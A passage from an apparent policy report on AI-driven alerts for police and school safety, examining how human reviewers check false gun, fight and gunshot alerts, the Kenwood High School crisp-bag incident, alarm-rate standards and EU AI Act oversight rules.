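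In the invented control room, about one alert in 160 is true, and the software detects about 11 of the 12 emergencies each day. If the operator failed to recognise 30% of those, the control room would respond to fewer than eight. A vendor could accurately claim that its software detects 90% of emergencies, even though the software and operator together would catch only 63%.

The 30% is only an illustration. A fight in the middle of the picture is much easier to see than a tool in a cluttered image, and the alert tells the operator what to look for. But a struggle may cover the lens or last only a few seconds. Of the merged and filtered alerts described earlier, 26% were true. Operators checking those alerts would see a real emergency about one time in four, which should make emergencies easier to recognize.

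Emergencies are much harder to find in unflagged streams than among alerts because they are far rarer there. Operators who glanced at random streams in quiet moments would probably catch very few of the emergencies the software missed.

### Checking an alert through the wearer's camera

Operators can't check alerts from a body-worn camera as well because the camera doesn't show the person wearing it. If a fixed camera raises a false alert about a fight, the operator can often see both people and realise they are hugging. A chest camera may show the same hug as a dark coat pressed against the lens. The operator can't safely conclude from that picture either that there is a fight or that nothing is wrong.

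The viewpoint also affects how people interpret actions they can see. Turner, Caruso and colleagues (2019), in *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage*, ran eight experiments with 2,119 participants. In the first, people watched real police incidents, including two shootings, from either a body-worn camera or a car's dashboard camera. Those who watched body-worn footage rated the officer's actions as less intentional, with an average of 5.10 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.61 for dashboard footage. They also blamed the officer less.

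The gap between the cameras seems to arise because people pay less attention to someone they can't see. In staged clips of simple actions, such as kicking over a bin, the average rating was 4.97 when the camera hid the wearer's body. It rose to 6.46 when the wearer's arms or feet were visible, about the same as with a dashboard camera. Showing the wearer's name and photograph instead made little difference. Asking people to imagine the officer's point of view did not change the gap, which suggests that sympathy with the wearer was not the cause.

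*Look there!*, a later paper on recorded police encounters, also found that body-camera footage made officers' actions seem less intentional. However, neither result means that an operator would overlook a fight. Turner and colleagues showed short clips without sound, usually on a loop, and afterwards asked what the wearer had intended. An operator usually has sound, sees the event once and has to decide within seconds whether the wearer needs help.

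The findings are most relevant when the wearer is causing the trouble. If an officer shoves someone, an operator may think it was an accident and that the situation is still under control. When somebody attacks the officer, the attacker may be the most visible person in the picture. By the same reasoning, the attack might seem more deliberate, but the experiments did not test this.

A label that appears before the stream could also influence how the operator interprets the video. An operator who reads "possible fight" may briefly mistake two people carrying a sofa through a doorway for people wrestling, and one who reads "raised voices" may be slow to recognise an attack. The effect would depend on whether the label was correct, since a correct label could help the operator know where to look.

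One experiment by Turner and colleagues seems relevant because participants read a police report before some of them watched video. The average rating of the officer's intent was 2.10 among people who read only the report, 3.09 among those who then watched body-worn footage, and 3.63 among those who then watched dashboard footage. The video evidently changed how people understood the event, so they were not simply accepting the report. But every participant read the report, so the experiment can't show how people would have judged the video without it.

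A direct test would show operators the same body-worn footage with a correct label, a wrong label or no label. Some clips should have a blocked lens, and the researchers should record how often operators say they can't tell what is happening. If operators confidently report a fight in blocked footage whenever it is labelled as one, their check adds very little to the software's output.

### The gun that the software could not see

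On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed a 16-year-old student and wounded another before killing himself. The school's Omnilert gun-detection software was active but did not detect his gun.

Omnilert told Undark that the location had cameras, but that the student had not shown the gun in view of the cameras running the software. Lowering the alert threshold would not have helped, because the software had no image of the gun to analyse. There was no alert for anyone to check, unlike in the false alarm that brought police to Kenwood High School near Baltimore later that year.

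The Antioch case shows that the lack of an alert can be uninformative even when a system is on and working as designed. It is not an example of automation bias, because nothing suggests that staff took the lack of an alert as a sign of safety. Omnilert has since recommended that schools run gun detection on all eligible cameras where they can. This would reduce the gaps in coverage, but cameras still could not see a gun in a bag or under a coat. An alert at the first shot would also have come very late, because the student fired all ten shots within 17 seconds.

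Some systems are designed so that staff rely on the absence of an alert. At a building entrance, for example, staff normally let people in if a weapons scanner raises no alarm. According to police, a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife in his backpack through his school's Evolv AI scanners in 2022 and later attacked a classmate. In a 2024 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about its products.

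The gaps in a body-worn camera's coverage move with the officer. Operators may also not know that a system has stopped working, as at Willesden Green. In Copenhagen, downtime kept the software from processing about a quarter of emergency calls, and dispatchers could not tell those calls from ones in which the software had found nothing.

The earlier calculation, in which the lack of an alert made an emergency ten times less likely, applies only when the camera is picking up what is happening. If the lens is covered or the camera is off, the lack of an alert does not make an emergency any less likely. A struggle can cover the lens or knock the camera off, so a stream that suddenly goes dark and quiet may be a reason to call the officer.

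## Does a human check stop a false alert from sending police?

A human check stops a false alert only if its result reaches everyone who can send police. At Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, three reviewers cancelled a false gun alert within about two minutes, but armed police still arrived 17 minutes later. At a school in Florida, the vendor's own reviewers let a false alert through. Reviewers who check gunshot alerts are harder to judge, because police who find nothing at the scene often can't tell whether anyone fired a gun.

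This evidence comes from fixed cameras and microphones, but an alert from a body-worn camera would go through similar steps: software detects something, a person reviews it, and someone cancels the alert or sends help.

### The alert at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's public schools began using Omnilert's gun-detection software in 2023. It checks images from the schools' existing cameras for guns in plain view. The district said it had over 7,000 cameras, while the state's education inspector later counted 9,500. The three-year contract is worth $2.6 million, according to The Baltimore Banner.

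On the evening of 20 October 2025, four students were waiting outside the school for a ride home after football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had a bag of Doritos. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025), except for the 7:21 dispatch time, which comes from the students' lawsuit as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

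| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends an alert about a possible gun |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Three reviewers look at the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 pm | Police send officers to the school, according to the lawsuit |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives |

The software issued a false alert, and Omnilert's staff didn't correct it. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, the company said the image its staff received closely resembled a gun and was "verified and forwarded within seconds" to the district. According to the lawsuit, the alert had a 90% confidence rating. Such a score can be badly misleading where guns are rare, unless the company has calibrated it on similar footage.

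The district's review caught the false alert. Its head of school safety, a safety manager and a county police officer who works with schools all looked at the alert and, according to the lawsuit, recognised a bag of crisps. Omnilert then sent a cancellation notice to everyone who had received the alert, and the district's procedure required nothing more.

When police arrived, they treated the students as possible gunmen. According to the lawsuit, at least six cars came, and officers, many with guns drawn, ordered all four students to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. Fox News reported in *Police swarm student after AI security system mistakes bag of chips* (2025) that officers then looked at the flagged images and found the crisp bag in a nearby bin. Body-worn camera footage shows an officer telling the students, "AI's not the best."

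### How the principal missed the cancellation

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, which investigated after several complaints, gave the most detailed explanation. According to The Banner's account of the office's November 2025 report, 15 people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police.

The principal received the alert as a text message. She followed its link to a video, paused it and zoomed in to see what the student was holding. The cancellation came as a separate text. The inspector found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook it, presumably because the enlarged picture filled the screen and any notification would have appeared only briefly. The principal told investigators that she had also tried to contact safety staff. She said she noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the school grounds.

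This explanation makes most sense if she was already looking at the picture when the cancellation arrived. But the lawsuit alleges that she opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the reviewers had cancelled it. If so, the cancellation was already on her phone, and she must have opened the older message without noticing the newer one. The district's timeline shows when she contacted the officer but not when she opened the alert. Her phone or Omnilert's records might show when she opened it.

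Either way, the design made the mistake possible, because the principal could study the evidence for the alert without seeing that the reviewers had rejected it. According to the lawsuit, she then sent a screenshot to the school's police officer. A screenshot can't update, so anyone who received it would see a possible gun but not the cancellation.

The principal may also have been unsure what the alert required her to do. When the district launched the system, its head of school safety stressed that "seconds matter" and said that alerts would go to administrators, school police officers and the county police, according to WYPR's *Baltimore County schools roll out new gun detection system this week* (2023). After the Kenwood incident, the district said that only its central safety staff were supposed to validate alerts and that other staff received them "for awareness". A principal who receives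 a picture of a possible gunman at her own school is likely to feel that she should act.

The records do not show whether anyone had made this clear to her. District staff told investigators that principals had been trained in person before the system went live, but there were no attendance logs to prove it. According to the inspector, the district held only a few meetings about the alerts and gave no individual training, although staff could take a course online. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a summary of reporting by Ars Technica, goes further and says that the principal had no Omnilert training, which the missing logs alone wouldn't prove.

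Alert fatigue doesn't explain her mistake well either, because she took this alert seriously, looked closely at the picture and asked for help. Her error was closer to automation bias, because she acted on a false alert when evidence against it was available. But it is a poor example of automation bias, since she hadn't seen the most important piece of that evidence.

### How the cancelled alert became a police call

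The principal's report came eleven minutes after the cancellation, so there was time to stop the response. School hours had ended, so the school's police officer called the local precinct. The first officers to arrive were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

That description was much more certain than the alert, which only flagged an object as a possible gun. According to UA.News, the principal said in her message that the object "might not" be a weapon. If so, her doubt had been lost by the time the officers set out. A patrol officer who hears that someone has a weapon has good reason to arrive prepared for one, but might start by looking at the picture if told that software has flagged an object.

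The police also had the information to call off the response. Ten of their staff had received the alert, and one of the three people who cancelled it worked for the department. But the precinct was now handling a report from a school police officer, and cancelling an alert in Omnilert does not cancel a police call. According to WMAR-2 News, the inspector warned that the district loses control over alert notifications once police become involved.

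Lon Engel, a lawyer for the students, asks why none of the ten told the officers on their way to the school. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, he also says the principal overrode the cancellation. That implies she knew about it, which contradicts both her account and the inspector's. The lawsuit alleges that the responding officers had the picture of Allen with the crisps but did not look at it before drawing their guns. If that is true, the officers missed another check that could have worked.

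Accounts differ on the order of events. Fox News reported that superintendent Myriam Rogers said on a conference call that the principal had already begun arranging a police response despite the cancellation. According to the district's timeline, the principal reported to the officer 11 minutes after the cancellation. The timeline is probably more reliable because the district and the police published it after reviewing the incident.

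A police control room would have fewer handovers, because the operator who checks an alert from an officer's camera may also be the person who sends help. The operator could also ask the officer by radio what is happening. But some agencies send alerts to supervisors' phones as well, which creates a similar risk. A supervisor who sees "possible fight" while driving might send two cars just as the crime center dismisses the alert. The officers in those cars would arrive expecting violence, which could make a tense but peaceful conversation more dangerous.

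### What "fewer than 1%" means

The district's system has produced thousands of alerts since 2023, and the inspector reported that fewer than 1% required staff to contact police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* says the inspector found that 99% of the alerts were false positives, but that doesn't follow from the figure in the Banner's account.

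An alert can be correct without requiring a call to police. For example, the software might detect the gun on a school police officer's belt. At Willesden Green, supervisors had a separate button for alerts of this kind. Staff might also reasonably call police about a false alert, such as one triggered by a very realistic toy. The 1% figure therefore measures how often staff needed the police, not the system's precision.

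That precision may still be very low, because students rarely carry guns openly at school. Calculating it would require the district to publish how many alerts showed a real gun, including guns carried by police.

Engel told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. Across 9,500 cameras, that would be one false alert per camera about every two years. If each took two minutes to review, as the Kenwood alert did, the district's reviewers would spend 24 minutes a day on them. That workload is manageable if Engel's number is right, but someone outside the review team could also act on any of those alerts.

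### Who blames what

Omnilert and the district at first defended the system by separating the software from what people did afterwards. Rogers said the program did what it was supposed to do, which was to alert people so they could look. Omnilert said its involvement ended once the alert was marked as resolved. Both statements describe the design accurately, but the system was also designed to send the picture to people who were not supposed to act on it.

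The company's position had shifted slightly by November 2026. It told WMAR-2 News that the students' experience "should not have happened" and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". It also defended sending people any picture that could show a firearm, saying that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. That is a good reason to have a reviewer look at a doubtful picture, but a much weaker one for sending it to ten police staff before the review has finished, because a mistake is far more dangerous once officers draw their guns.

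The company and the inspector also disagree about what the software got wrong. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting on the crisp bag and other problems with the image. The inspector said the software had reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip or pocket, and had not detected the bag as a threat. Allen said that police had shown him the picture and that it looked like a bag of crisps. The Baltimore Banner reported that Omnilert declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy.

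If the lighting caused the false alert, better cameras might help prevent another. If the software reacts to the way someone holds an object, students could trigger it with phones, drinks and many other things.

Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believed that race played a part after the inspector found no bias. According to the Banner, the inspector reasoned that the software considers only a moving object, not a person's race or gender. That rules out one kind of discrimination, but software that ignores race can still make more mistakes with some groups, for instance if it has trouble distinguishing a dark object from a dark-skinned hand. Comparing false-alert rates for different groups of students would be a better test. Davis also asked whether the principal would have reported white students, but testing the software can't answer that because it was her decision.

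The district responded that the report's findings supported its own review. It agreed to adopt the recommendations and said that all administrators and its police partners had retrained in November 2025. Davis told the Banner that the incident still affects Allen, who is in therapy and avoids the benches where police detained him.

The four students sued on 17 November 2026, naming defendants including Omnilert, the county, its school board and the principal. Kelleher's *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun* reports that the students accuse the defendants of violating their right to be free from unreasonable searches and seizures. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* lists false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence among the other claims. The students want damages and a court order stopping the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures.

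The lawsuit also quotes texts in which the principal and the school's police officer joked about the mistake afterwards. These may help explain why the families also want the school, the police and the company to recognise that what happened was unacceptable. No court has ruled on the lawsuit's allegations. Omnilert said it would respond in court, while the school system and the police declined to comment.

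### The clarinet in Florida

A false alert led to a lockdown at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, and no one had sent staff a cancellation. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that ZeroEyes' software mistook a student's clarinet for a gun. ZeroEyes' analysts are supposed to confirm each detection before the company notifies a school or the police, but police still came to the school.

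Jacobs concludes that this human check "apparently failed", which is true if the analysts' job was to tell a clarinet from a gun. But the student may have been holding the clarinet like a gun, as suggested by the principal's message asking parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon. An analyst who saw this briefly and from a distance might reasonably alert the school to a possible gun, because waiting for certainty could be disastrous if the gun were real.

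Omnilert's reviewers made the same kind of mistake at Kenwood. The main difference is that Baltimore County had a second group of reviewers, who corrected it within two minutes. The second group may have done better because they had to decide whether the image justified calling the police, a stricter test than whether an object might be a gun. It may also have helped that they worked for the district, which has to deal with the consequences if armed officers confront its students.

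A vendor has less reason to worry about false alerts than about missed guns. If its reviewers reject a real gun, the company may be blamed for a death, whereas most of the harm from a false alert falls on the people at the school. This could make reviewers too willing to approve doubtful alerts, even if nobody tells them to. The same concern could apply to Axon's trained reviewers for Vision, depending on what the company asks them to decide and how it measures their work.

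Two incidents cannot show how well either company's reviewers usually perform, because the reviewers may reject thousands of false alerts about umbrellas and phones that the public never hears about. The Florida school district pays $250,000 for ZeroEyes, but it did not say how many alerts were real or how often the software made mistakes. The most useful figures would be the share of false detections that reviewers reject and the share of real guns that they reject by mistake.

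### Gunshot detection and the empty street

Gunshot detection also relies on the vendor's reviewers. ShotSpotter, the best-known American system, uses microphones on roofs and poles. When several microphones pick up a loud bang, software estimates where it came from by comparing when the sound reached each one. An employee of the vendor, SoundThinking, then listens to the recording and decides, usually within a minute, whether to alert the police. The reviewer can't see the scene, so a firework or a backfiring car can be hard to rule out.

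Chicago's Office of Inspector General studied just over 50,000 alerts that passed this review between January 2020 and May 2021. Its August 2021 report found that police had recorded evidence of a gun crime after about 9% of them. New York City's comptroller found a similar pattern in a June 2024 audit. In June 2023, New York police responded to 940 alerts and classified them as follows:

| Police finding | Alerts | Share |
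|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unfounded | 47 | 5% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |

Someone may have fired a gun even when officers find nothing, so these figures don't show that about nine in ten alerts were false. The shooter might have missed, picked up the spent cartridge cases and left before police arrived. Revolvers don't eject cases. Officers searching in the dark may miss a case in long grass, particularly if the estimated location is slightly wrong, and witnesses may not want to talk to police.

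The New York figures therefore put precision, the share of alerts that were true, somewhere between 13% and 95%. The lower figure applies if none of the unconfirmed alerts was a real shooting, and the higher if all of them were. Even the 13% depends on officers being right about the confirmed cases, since a cartridge case on the pavement could be left over from an earlier shooting.

SoundThinking objected to the New York audit, arguing that an unconfirmed alert is not necessarily false. That is true, but the company's own figure of 97% accuracy may be too high because it treats unreported false alerts as correct. The figure comes from an analysis that the company commissioned, which counted errors reported by its police customers. An officer who finds an empty street usually can't tell whether the sound was a firework, so many false alerts could go unreported.

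A better test would compare a random sample of alerts with independent evidence, such as video from nearby cameras. Testers could also set off fireworks and fire guns safely at known times, without telling the reviewers which was which. That would measure how often reviewers pass a harmless bang or reject a real shot. Tests using only gunfire would show how many shots the system misses, but not how often it alerts the police to fireworks.

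Unconfirmed alerts cause problems even if many are real. The New York comptroller found that officers spent about 427 hours in June 2023 on alerts that they did not confirm as shootings, or roughly half an hour each. Chicago's inspector general found that some officers had cited frequent alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching people. A mistaken alert could therefore affect people who were nowhere near the original noise.

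These records rarely show which step failed, if any. If the noise was a firework, both the software and the reviewer got it wrong, and the dispatcher acted on their mistake. If it was a real shot and the shooter had gone, every step may have worked but the police arrived too late. At Kenwood, the steps could be separated because there was a picture, a record of the cancellation and a timeline.

An agency could identify false alerts much more easily with body-worn cameras than with gunshot sensors. If officers respond to an alert about a fight and find a quiet street, the recording may show whether the fight had ended or never happened. Someone would still have to watch the footage afterwards and record the answer. If the agency logged only what the arriving officers found, then, like Chicago and New York, it couldn't tell a false alert from a real incident that ended before they arrived.

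## Which alert designs and working practices help?

The two changes with the best experimental support are showing how likely an event is, which helps people divide their attention better, and letting people check the evidence, which leads to far fewer mistakes. Hospitals have also cut their alarms by more than half, but the published results don't show whether nurses responded faster. Support for limits on the number of alerts, planted tests and rules about who can cancel an alert comes mainly from experience and expert advice. None of this evidence comes from live alerts on body-worn cameras.

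### Showing how likely an event is

Most systems either send an alert or do not, but a graded system has at least one level in between. It might send a red alarm when the software detects a fight with fairly high confidence and an amber warning when its confidence is lower. Designers do this by adding a second, higher confidence threshold. The levels do not indicate how serious the event would be.

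Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested the idea in 1988. Participants did a tracking task while watching four numbers and deciding whether they showed a "signal". Graded alerts, which showed how likely a signal was, helped people divide their attention between the two tasks and didn't necessarily add to their mental load. But only four people took part, and graded alerts did better than ordinary ones only when the workload was high.

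Psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin published a larger test in 2014. Sixty people spent about 15 minutes running part of a simulated chemical plant. They worked out orders for chemicals while a system checked a container every eight seconds and alerted them to possible faults. Half of them received every alert as a red alarm. The others received the same number of alerts, split into 16 red alarms, 14 of them true, and 52 less reliable amber warnings. Half of each group could also open a picture of the container to check it before deciding.

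| Type of alert | Acted on it, with no way to check | Acted at once, with a check available | Checked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary red alarm | 67% | 1% | 92% |
| Red alarm in the graded system | 99% | 63% | 37% |
| Amber warning in the graded system | 31% | 1% | 92% |

People with the graded system completed more orders, whether or not they could check. They also made fewer mistakes about the containers, but only when they couldn't check. Control-room operators can usually open the stream, so the main benefit for them might be more time for calls and other work.

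The graded system didn't remove the cry-wolf effect, since people who couldn't check ignored most of the amber warnings. In the invented control room described earlier, merging repeated alerts left 12 false alerts and 0.45 true ones an hour. If the red level included 60% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones, about 53% of red alarms would be true, compared with 1.5% of amber warnings.

If operators opened alerts at the rates in the table's first column, they would open about four graded alerts an hour and see 72% of the emergencies that the software detected, compared with about eight alerts and 67% without grading. But with grading they would still miss about three emergencies a day among the amber warnings. Opening all 12 or so alerts would take only about four minutes an hour, so it would be safer to open every alert and use the colours to decide the order.

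The Berlin participants accepted most red alarms without checking them, although one in eight was false. Accepting an alarm unchecked may be sensible for a container, but a police operator should still look at the live video before sending armed officers.

### Giving operators the evidence

In the Berlin experiment, people made far fewer wrong decisions but completed fewer orders when they could check the picture. The check was unusually good because it showed for certain whether a container was faulty. A container with 15 green marks was fine and one with 16 was faulty.

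In a similar experiment by Bustamante in 2008, people who checked an alert still had at least a 12% chance of being wrong. Checking helped people with ordinary alerts but not those with graded ones, perhaps because the grade already gave them enough information. Checking body-worn video is closer to this imperfect check, since a dark coat against the lens may be a hug or an attack.

A short clip from before the alert could make the video easier to interpret. If an operator can see that two people were smiling and holding out their arms ten seconds earlier, the dark coat on screen probably belongs to someone giving a hug. The camera already keeps recent footage in its buffer, so the system could send the last 15 seconds with each alert.

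This idea is reasonable but untested, and it has drawbacks. Watching the clip first would delay the operator's view of the live stream, so the screen should show the two side by side. At Axon's estimate of 2 megabits per second, a 15-second clip would be about 4 megabytes, and sending it over a weak connection could interrupt the live video. An agency could test the idea by giving operators the same alerts with and without the clip, then comparing their mistakes and response times.

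### What police asked for

In *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals*, Zhou, Park and colleagues (2026) interviewed five police officers in Virginia and later asked nine to try a tool for analysing video from patrol robots. The researchers had filmed actors performing 156 scripted events on a university campus. For each possible event, the tool showed a still image, a description, the reason for the alert and a confidence level of high, medium or low.

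Six of the nine said they could dismiss many false alarms at a glance with these details. They also wanted to adjust thresholds and alerts to suit each agency and role, so that a supervisor and a crime-center officer could receive different messages. One sergeant wanted someone to review the software's detections before they reached frontline staff. Others wanted custom alerts for serious events such as assaults, with a person checking even the low-confidence ones.

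How the tool chooses a still image would need more thought for body-worn cameras. It picked the frame with the most distinct objects, which suits a robot's view of a car park. In a struggle, that frame might come from before the attack, when nothing was blocking the lens.

Confidence labels could also mislead. One detective said he could rely more on a detection marked "high", but that is safe only if such detections are correct more often than others. The published accuracy scores combine all three confidence levels, so they don't show whether this is the case. Any agency using such labels should check its own records to see how often detections at each level are correct. Explanations need the same caution, because police officers in an earlier study trusted software only when its advice matched their own view, even when the advice came with an explanation.

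Officers liked the tool despite its errors, but they were using it to review recordings. Almost a third of the segments in the footage contained an event. The tool found 66% of these, and about 47% of its detections were correct. These figures imply that it also flagged roughly a third of the ordinary segments. With a new segment every 25 seconds, it would produce about 50 false alerts per camera per hour on ordinary footage. An investigator can skip past false alerts in a recording, but 200 live streams would produce about 10,000 an hour.

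Several officers distinguished between events that warrant a live alert and events that matter in later review. One said that skateboarding "isn't alert-worthy, but it matters later". A control room could apply this distinction by logging minor events without notifying anyone.

### How many alerts can one operator handle?

The best-known limits on alarm rates come from process industries such as oil and chemicals. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999, and the fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). The International Society of Automation's standard, ISA-18.2, uses similar limits. According to the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), the target is about one alarm per operator every ten minutes, and more than two in that time is poor. The table compares these rates with some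 from earlier in the report.

| Setting | Alerts per hour |
|---|---|
| French railway trial | About 1 |
| Target for a process-plant operator | 6 |
| Highest manageable long-term average for a process-plant operator | 12 |
| Invented control room, repeated alerts merged | About 12 |
| Invented control room, every alert shown | About 72 |
| Cannes film festival | 119 |

The guidance also describes an alarm flood, which starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five. A plant should spend less than 1% of its time in a flood. The unmerged alerts in the invented room would, on average, exceed the starting rate all day, and the rate in Cannes was almost twice that rate.

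Many plants have far more alarms than these targets allow. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note on human performance in the oil and gas industry, reports actual averages of 900 to 2,000 alarms a day, compared with the recommended 144.

The limits assume that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond. Emerson's *Alarm Management by Numbers* says they come largely from the practical experience of companies on the committees that wrote them. The version of the article in the trade magazine *Chemical Engineering* adds that validating the limits would take more research on how operators perform.

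Researchers at Louisiana State University have tested higher alarm rates on a pipeline simulator. Uhack (2010), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, found that 39 participants performed much worse when the rate rose from 10 to 20 alarms per ten minutes. The participants responded faster when the display grouped alarms by category instead of listing them by time. In a follow-up, *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (2011), pipeline operators worked through one-hour scenarios with 15 to 30 alarms every ten minutes.

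Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports that the professionals took about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest alarm rate and nearly 26 at the highest, when low-priority alarms began to accumulate. It concludes that the official limits are probably cautious, but warns that alarm rates mean little without information about the operator's other tasks.

That warning matters for police because an operator may dismiss a false fight alert in 20 seconds but spend ten minutes helping an officer in a real fight. A limit on the minutes of work that alerts create would therefore be more useful than a fixed number of alerts. Twelve alerts an hour might suit an operator who does nothing else but be too many for a dispatcher who also answers calls.

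### Switching off alarms that need no action

Boston Medical Center, an American hospital, achieved one of the largest reported reductions in alarms. Staff had found that most alarms on a heart unit were low-level warnings, often about minor changes in heart rate. According to *Getting a Handle on Telemetry Alarms*, by the patient-safety organisation ECRI, the hospital adopted the principle that every audible alarm must require action.

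The hospital widened the limits that set off heart-rate alarms, switched off the sound for many warnings and let nurses change the settings for individual patients. WGBH's *Silencing Many Hospital Alarms Leads to Better Health Care* (2014) reports that staff also upgraded some warnings, such as a pause in heart rhythm, to the "crisis" level.

*Boston Medical Center reduces cardiac unit alarms by 89%*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that weekly alarms on the unit fell from 87,823 to 9,967. The hospital attributed no harm to the changes. It later extended them to all 310 beds with this kind of heart monitoring, and ECRI reports that alarms fell 60% across the hospital.

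This is strong evidence that a hospital can remove many alarms, because such a sudden drop is unlikely to be a coincidence. The evidence that patients were safer is weaker, because the trial on the first unit lasted six weeks and had no comparison group. It could easily have missed a rare delay in treating someone whose alarm no longer sounded.

For existing plants, the IChemE Safety Centre suggests starting with "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. Before changing the settings, a team can use the previous month's records to work out what operators would have seen under the new ones. A police force could do the same with a month of saved alerts, but would also need to check whether the new settings would have hidden any real emergency.

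An alert type should be removed if no one can name an action it would lead to, as with the litter alerts that TfL switched off in London. Low precision alone is not a good enough reason to remove one. A French railway system produced hundreds of alerts for every intervention, but one of them led staff to a person on the Eurostar tracks.

Some alerts are only useless at certain times. Slaugenhaupt, in *From managing to optimizing alarms*, describes three ways to suppress an alarm under ISA-18.2:

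- An operator can silence it temporarily, for example while an officer is in a training exercise.
- The system can suppress it under defined conditions, such as gunshots at a police shooting range.
- Staff can take it out of service while they repair the equipment.

Slaugenhaupt also recommends suppressing later alarms that have the same cause as one the operator has already seen. This would help if six officers' cameras all detected the same fight, but it could also hide an attack on a second officer around the corner. The system should therefore still show which cameras sent the later alerts.

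### Planted tests and feedback

Airport software tests screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A control room could similarly add recorded or staged emergencies to its alerts and see whether operators recognise them. The screen would have to reveal the test as soon as an operator tried to send help, so that officers weren't sent to an emergency that wasn't happening.

Planting test emergencies among the alerts would also make emergencies less rare, which might help because people often miss rare targets. In the invented room with merged alerts, an operator would receive about 100 alerts in an eight-hour shift, fewer than four of them true. Four test emergencies would roughly double the share of alerts that show an emergency, from 3.6% to 7%. That is probably too small an increase to stop operators missing emergencies, so the tests would mainly be useful for measuring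 how often operators miss one.

In a separate equipment test, staff could play a known fight clip through the software once a shift and confirm that an alert reaches the operator's screen. This would have exposed the failed processor at Willesden Green sooner, although it couldn't show whether a particular officer's lens was covered.

Operators also need to learn what happened after they sent help or dismissed an alert. The Berlin participants first practised on 60 containers and heard a sound after each wrong decision, so they learned how far to trust red and amber. The experiment therefore doesn't show that colours help people who never get this feedback.

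To give control-room operators feedback, officers arriving at the scene could record whether there had been a fight, and a reviewer could watch a random sample of dismissed alerts. Without that sample, operators would learn about the false alerts they had accepted but not the true ones they had dismissed. Staff are more likely to report mistakes honestly if the agency promises, as TfL did in London, to use the results for training and not for discipline.

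### One reviewer and one cancellation

One person should be clearly responsible for each alert, and everyone who receives the alert should see that person's decision. The best argument for this rule is the failure at Kenwood High School, where a principal acted on an alert that reviewers had already cancelled. However, a single incident can't show how many mistakes the rule would prevent.

The safest arrangement is for the reviewer to check each alert before anyone else sees it. If the reviewer doesn't answer within, say, 30 seconds, the alert should go to a named substitute. One reviewer could handle 12 alerts an hour, because 20-second checks would take up 7% of the reviewer's time and the average wait before a check began would be under a second. With several hundred alerts an hour, the reviewer would fall behind.

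If other people receive the alert early, they should get a link to a single record instead of a copy of the picture. When the reviewer cancels the alert, the word "cancelled" should cover the picture, even for someone who has already opened it. The record also needs to connect to the police dispatch system so that a cancellation reaches the dispatcher and any officers on their way. The system should keep prompting those officers until they confirm they have seen the cancellation.

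Reviewers can make mistakes, so cancelling an alert shouldn't stop someone with new information from asking for help. For example, a supervisor who hears an officer scream on the radio should be able to send a car at once. But anyone who wants to act only on the picture from a cancelled alert should first check who cancelled it and why, then talk to that person. An officer's own emergency button should bypass the review.

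### What the EU's human-oversight rule requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These include AI intended to dispatch police or other emergency services, or to decide which emergencies they should respond to first. A system whose alerts lead a control room to send officers to a fight would probably count. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers have postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses like this.

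Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to ignore or reverse an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires an agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

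For systems that identify people from a distance, for example by matching faces, an extra rule requires at least two qualified people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The police can be exempted if EU or national lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate.

Even if an agency follows these procedures, its staff could still check alerts poorly. The officers in Cannes were free to reject any alert, but a new one arrived about every 30 seconds. Skitka's students often followed an automated aid's wrong instructions, even when she had told them they must check them.

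Two reviewers may also miss the same things, particularly if the second knows what the first decided. Regulators could learn more by asking for procedures and also for results, such as how many planted emergencies reviewers recognised, how many false alerts they rejected and how long they took.

### A trial for body-worn alerts

A police force should first test the software by recording its alerts without showing them to operators. Reviewers would decide which alerts were true, using definitions written before the trial. They would also look for incidents the software missed by comparing the alerts with injury reports, radio calls for help and complaints. This would show how the software performed before its alerts affected how anyone worked.

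A few weeks would be enough to count the false alerts, but estimating how many attacks the software misses could take much longer. Suppose the force has two serious attacks on officers a week. If the software detects about 90% of them, the researchers would need about 139 attacks, or 70 weeks of data, to estimate the detection rate to within five percentage points. Even if the software missed none of the first 30 attacks, its true miss rate could be about 10%.

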